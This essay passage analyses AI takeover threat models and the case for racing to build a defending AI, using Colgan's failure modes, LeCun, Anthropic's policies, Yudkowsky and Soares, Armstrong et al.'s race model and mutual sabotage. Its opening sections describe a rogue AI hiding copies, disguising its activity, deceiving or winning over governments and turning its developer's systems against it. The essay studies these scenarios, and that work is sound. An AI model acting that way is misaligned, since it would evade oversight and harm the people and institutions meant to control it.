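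Preparation makes the biggest difference in a takeover that lasts months. Suppose a prepared group of countries needs two days to find the AI and one day each to report it, agree on a response and carry it out, for a total of five days. An unprepared group needs 14 days to find it, 15 to report it, 60 to agree and 30 to act, for a total of 119. Both would finish within six months. But if the number of machines the AI controls doubles every two weeks, it would have 1.3 times as many after five days and about 360 times as many after 119. The unprepared group would be carrying out a plan made for a much smaller problem.

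A capable AI could also cause these delays. Colgan and colleagues describe four reasons why simpler measures might fail, all of which they say such an AI could bring about deliberately: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the developer's own systems against it, or people can't agree in time that they have lost control. A process with many members gives the AI more people to persuade or deceive, but the process can also survive the failure of any member it doesn't depend on.

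That danger grows over the years. Suppose a process has 20 member governments, and a rogue AI has a 3 percent chance each year of winning over each one. If the chances are independent, it has a 95 percent chance of winning over at least one within five years. Losing one small member might not matter, but losing China or the United States would, because the treaty drafts depend on both to enforce the rules. Relations between the two on AI are already getting worse. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI.

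If a rogue AI needed years to succeed, people could use that time to halt chip production, replace networks, install physical switches at power plants and learn from the AI's earlier moves. A process that wasn't prepared in advance would therefore have a reasonable chance, especially if the AI were only somewhat more capable than the people opposing it. Against a superintelligence, the process would need to keep the AI short of chips and electricity throughout, because delay helps whichever side is gaining resources faster.

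Even a slow process might need a defending AI to recognize a rogue AI that disguises its activity, detect attempts to manipulate the members, and remove hidden copies from millions of machines. The defending AI might not have to be as capable as the rogue one. A weaker system could notice unexplained electricity use and remove copies that containment had already cut off. Of these tasks, detecting manipulation by a superintelligence is the most likely to require comparable ability, because a weaker AI might be persuaded too. Governments would also have to trust the defending AI, and for some of them, a rival country would have built it.

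## The argument as a reason to race to the frontier

Some people conclude that careful developers should hurry to build a defending AI. They reason that if only an aligned AI of comparable power can stop a misaligned superintelligence, and careless developers are on their way to building a misaligned one, then careful developers have to build an aligned one first.

This conclusion depends on three assumptions that the original claim doesn't contain. They are that the careful developer's AI will be aligned despite being built in a hurry, that it will arrive first or soon enough to matter, and that someone else will build a dangerous AI if the careful developer holds back. Yudkowsky, one of the original claim's earliest defenders, opposes racing because he rejects the first assumption.

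### Who argues this way

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument briefly in a 2024 interview with TIME. He wanted companies to release AI models openly so that progress would be as fast as possible and "the bad guys always trail behind". Then, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI." He was answering a question about people who misuse AI, but later in the interview he extended the answer to AI that behaves badly "either by bad design or deliberately". He expected smarter, good AIs to take it down.

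Misuse and misalignment call for different defenses. If a criminal uses an AI to break into a bank, the AI is doing what its user wants, and the bank can defend itself with a newer model that does what the bank wants. Being ahead helps in this case because both sides control their AIs. But if nobody can reliably control the newest AI, the leading developer is the first to have an AI it can't reliably control. LeCun can treat the two cases alike because he thinks people will set AI's goals and won't give it a desire to dominate.

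Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, reproduces an earlier version of the argument that LeCun marked as not really serious. LeCun suggested that if someone built a malevolent general AI, people could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. With equal computing power, the narrow AI would win, because its opponent would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world. If this were right, nobody would need to race to the frontier, since the narrow AI would be enough. Byrnes instead expects the defender to be the one that has to divide its resources.

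Amodei's version of the argument is about governments. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from adversaries. This is mainly a defense against authoritarian states rather than misaligned AI. Amodei also mentions the danger of "autonomous misbehavior" by AI in his writing on AI policy. A lead over China reduces that danger only if the democracies use the extra time to make their own AI safer.

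Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a reason for working at the frontier that doesn't involve one AI fighting another. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers may need large models to prove that such models are dangerous. Anthropic admitted that this research could speed up the technology it was worried about. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it. By the time of the release, the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

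These reasons support staying near the frontier more than being first. A laboratory a few months behind could still study most of the dangers, though it couldn't study a new one until its rivals had created it. Anthropic also described a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable and people must not build very advanced AI. It wrote that until it had enough evidence against this scenario, it should always act as though the scenario might be true, which is hard to do while racing.

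Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to the racing argument. The company argues that if one developer paused to make its AI safer while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a reason not to pause alone, and it relies on the assumption that others will build dangerous AI anyway.

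### Working through the numbers

A small model can show how much the argument depends on each assumption. If the careful laboratory stays out, there is a chance r that a rival builds a superintelligence and a chance m that the rival's AI is misaligned, so the risk of a misaligned superintelligence is r × m.

If the careful laboratory races, let f be the chance that it finishes first. Haste may change both AIs' chances of being misaligned, so let m1 be that chance for the careful laboratory's AI and m2 for the rival's. The risk is then f × m1 + (1 − f) × m2. The numbers in the table are only illustrations.

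| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Rival builds it if the careful laboratory stays out (r) | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Rival's AI is misaligned without a race (m) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Careful laboratory finishes first (f) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Its AI is misaligned after a race (m1) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rival's AI is misaligned after a race (m2) | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Risk without racing | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Risk with racing | 0.42 | about 0.27 |

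In the first example, racing raises the risk from 30 to 42 percent, even though the careful laboratory's AI is much safer than its rival's and will probably arrive first. If someone is going to build a superintelligence anyway, racing cuts the chance of misalignment from 50 to 42 percent. But racing also makes it certain that someone builds one, and without the race there was a 40 percent chance that nobody would. Racing would lower the risk only if r, the chance that someone builds one without the race, were above 0.84. Even if the careful laboratory were certain to win, the risk with racing would be 30 percent, the same as without it.

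In the second example, the condition for racing to lower the risk is much easier to meet. The careful laboratory needs only a 15 percent chance of finishing first, because a rival is almost certain to build a superintelligence anyway and the careful laboratory's AI is one-sixth as likely to be misaligned as the rival's.

Many disagreements about racing are therefore disagreements about r, which depends on who is deciding. A single company can reasonably put r close to 1, since it has several strong competitors and even the best open-weight models are only a few months behind. The leading companies acting together, or the American and Chinese governments, can largely choose r. The argument for racing may therefore be sound for one company without being a sound objection to an agreement among all of them.

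Even if r is 1, racing may not help a careful laboratory that probably won't win. Racing lowers the risk by f × (m − m1) through the chance that the careful laboratory finishes first, but raises it by (1 − f) × (m2 − m) through the chance that a hurried rival does. If the laboratory has only a 10 percent chance of winning and the other numbers are the same as in the second example, the decrease is 5 percentage points and the increase is 4.5, so the risk falls only from 60 percent to 59.5 percent.

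Companies are also likely to overrate themselves. If five companies each believed they had a 70 percent chance of being first, their estimates would add up to 350 percent, when the total can't exceed 100. Each may be just as optimistic about m1, because people who thought their own company was careless would be less likely to work there. These errors all make racing look better than it is.

The model also assumes that the first superintelligence, if aligned, will stop every later misaligned one. Suppose instead that it has a 40 percent chance of failing. In the second example, the risk is then about 72 percent without racing and 56 percent with it, so the benefit of racing falls from about 30 percentage points to 16. In the first example, the harm from racing grows from 12 points to 23. So even someone who accepts premise 3 has less reason to race if, as Byrnes argues, an equally capable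 defender could still lose.

### When every developer races

In the small model, the effects of haste have to be guessed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives them from the teams' incentives. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

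Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1. The next table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1, so differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as precautions.

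| Number of teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding a third team to a two-team race increases the risk in every column here. But adding teams can lower the risk in the model if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case, only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

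In the case where everyone knows everything, a larger lead reduces the risk of disaster. Suppose the leading team is 0.3 ahead in capability and e is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could finish first by choosing a level just under 0.2. The second team would do this because it gets nothing if its rival succeeds, so even a small chance of success is better. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, where the second team can't beat it even with no precautions. The risk of disaster is then 70 percent, compared with 10 percent if the lead were 0.9.

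This partly supports the case for racing, since a careful laboratory with a large lead can take precautions without losing that lead. But a laboratory that nearly catches the leader makes things worse, because the leader responds by taking fewer precautions. A race to the frontier could easily end with several companies close together.

In the model, the racing argument may also be partly self-fulfilling. With two teams, halving e to 0.5 lowers the risk from 33 to 19 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and from 42 to 23 percent if each knows everyone's. A company raises e when it tells its staff that only its own success would be acceptable. If the company cared only about avoiding misalignment, a rival's aligned AI would suit it just as well, and it would gain nothing by skimping on safety to beat an equally careful rival.

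However, Armstrong and colleagues give all the teams the same values, so their model doesn't show whether a company that really is more careful than its rivals should enter the race. It does give a reason to doubt that such a company would stay careful. Benton (2026) describes similar pressure in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writing that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety because falling behind is too damaging.

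### If nobody can align the winner's AI

Yudkowsky and Soares think a careful laboratory has almost no advantage in the race. On their book's website, they answer the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* with a flat no. They argue that current methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend. An AI's preferences, they write, "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." They add that people usually solve such problems by trial and error, and that superintelligence leaves no room for error. The operators at Chernobyl had a well-understood reactor and safety manuals, which they neglected, but AI developers have no comparable manual.

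In the small model, this makes m, m1 and m2 all close to 1. If all three are 0.99 and r is 0.6, the risk is about 59 percent without racing and 99 percent with it, whoever wins. Even if all three were only 0.5, it wouldn't matter who finished first, because good intentions reduce the risk only if they make m1 lower than m2.

It is uncertain whether developers racing to the frontier could align a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares give them almost no chance, while Anthropic wrote more cautiously in 2023 that alignment could turn out to be anything from very easy to impossible. Recent Claude models caused severe harm less often than Mythos 5 in the simulated security test, so a developer's work can change how its AI behaves. But people can repeatedly test and correct those models, and Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about the first system too powerful to correct. A company racing to build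 that system would have less time for testing.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that stopping "might not even be all that hard" once world leaders recognize the danger, so they also think people can bring r down. Someone who agreed with them about alignment but thought a halt was impossible would have no good option, since racing wouldn't help either.

### If rivals respond with sabotage

A race between countries has a further problem, which perfect alignment wouldn't solve. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country that tries to dominate others through AI will provoke them to sabotage its project, because everyone would be in danger if it lost control of its AI, and its rivals would be at its mercy if it kept control. China would therefore have a reason to stop an American superintelligence project even if it were sure the AI would obey its makers.

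*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which countries deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country could start by spying on a rival's project and secretly corrupting its training. If that failed, it could openly attack the data center's cooling or power systems, and finally bomb the data center. Protecting the project would be difficult. Building a large data center underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and still leave it exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

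Sabotage could ruin the case for racing or make racing unnecessary. In the second example, if sabotage halved the careful laboratory's chance of finishing first, from 70 to 35 percent, the risk with racing would rise from 27 to 46 percent. If every country could stop every other country's project, nobody would build a superintelligence and the risk would fall to zero for as long as the standoff lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something like this standoff, though they don't want it to last for decades.

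Hendrycks and colleagues' argument depends on countries noticing a dangerous project in time and judging it correctly. A better training method might produce a sudden jump in capability at an ordinary-looking data center, while a false report might lead a country to attack a harmless data center. They recommend inspections, an agreed understanding of how each side would escalate, and data centers far from cities. In the race model, more information about rivals' capabilities usually increases the risk, because teams can use it only to decide how many safety precautions to skip. Inspections could reduce the risk if countries used them to stop dangerous projects. Threats between countries also do little to stop two American companies from racing each other.

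They also question how much risk a racer should accept. Before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of 10 percent or more rather than lose. Racing looks good in the second example because it reduces the risk to 27 percent, which is still about 90,000 times Compton's limit.

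*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary halt as unrealistic because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and it argues that countries would break a treaty that wasn't backed by the threat of force. It also favors continued competition in AI for economic and military strength, as long as no country tries to dominate the rest.

### Whether careful people should leave

In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio urges people who work at these companies not to take part in the race. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to release.

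Bengio also rejects the arguments that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China does and that each American company must get there first because only it will use the technology morally. He replies that neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to build such AI safely. In the model's terms, he thinks m1 is too high for every racer. In his speech at the UN Security Council in September, he complained that companies admit the catastrophic risks of their products but say they are locked in a race.

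One objection is that the winner could become less careful if safety researchers leave. If their departure raised m1 from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second example and changed nothing else, the risk would rise from about 27 to 40 percent. Bengio's argument therefore requires departures to do some good elsewhere, by slowing the race or helping people build something safer. In the same example, if the careful laboratory stayed out and r fell from 0.95 to below 0.44, the risk would be lower than if it raced. A few resignations alone are unlikely to lower r that much, but they might help persuade governments to intervene. Bengio doubts that sufficient regulation will arrive in time.

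His alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October. He describes LawZero as running its own race, and it answers to no shareholders, but how far it can fall behind the frontier still depends on what its AI is for. It can be well behind if the AI is meant to show governments a safer way to build AI, but not if the AI is meant to stop a rogue superintelligence and premise 3 is right.

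People who worry about the race can also act without following Bengio's advice exactly. Benton left Anthropic to join METR. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September, key colleagues who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe. Their support may be more persuasive because they still work there. But Coxon, whom Bengio quotes, describes an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept the race and try only to make their own part of it safe.

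### What the laboratories promise instead

Anthropic's record gives some evidence on whether a careful company at the frontier can influence the others. It published the first version of its safety policy in 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI also says the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company without leading models might have had less influence.

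Competition also changed Anthropic's own policy. The first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its AI reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." A personal defense of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That makes the change less of a reversal, but it also means the original promise was weakest under the conditions a race creates.

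Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models, where necessary, in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained or until the lead is gone. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it makes no firm promise about a close race with a careless rival, when the argument for racing is most tempting.

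Such conditional promises could still help. If several companies made them and could verify that the others were keeping them, each could slow down without handing the lead to a careless competitor. Verification is difficult, though, and Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also asks for governments to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. That authority would bind careless companies as well as careful ones, but to slow the race, it would also have to cover training and internal use, because a dangerous AI could cause harm before it was released.
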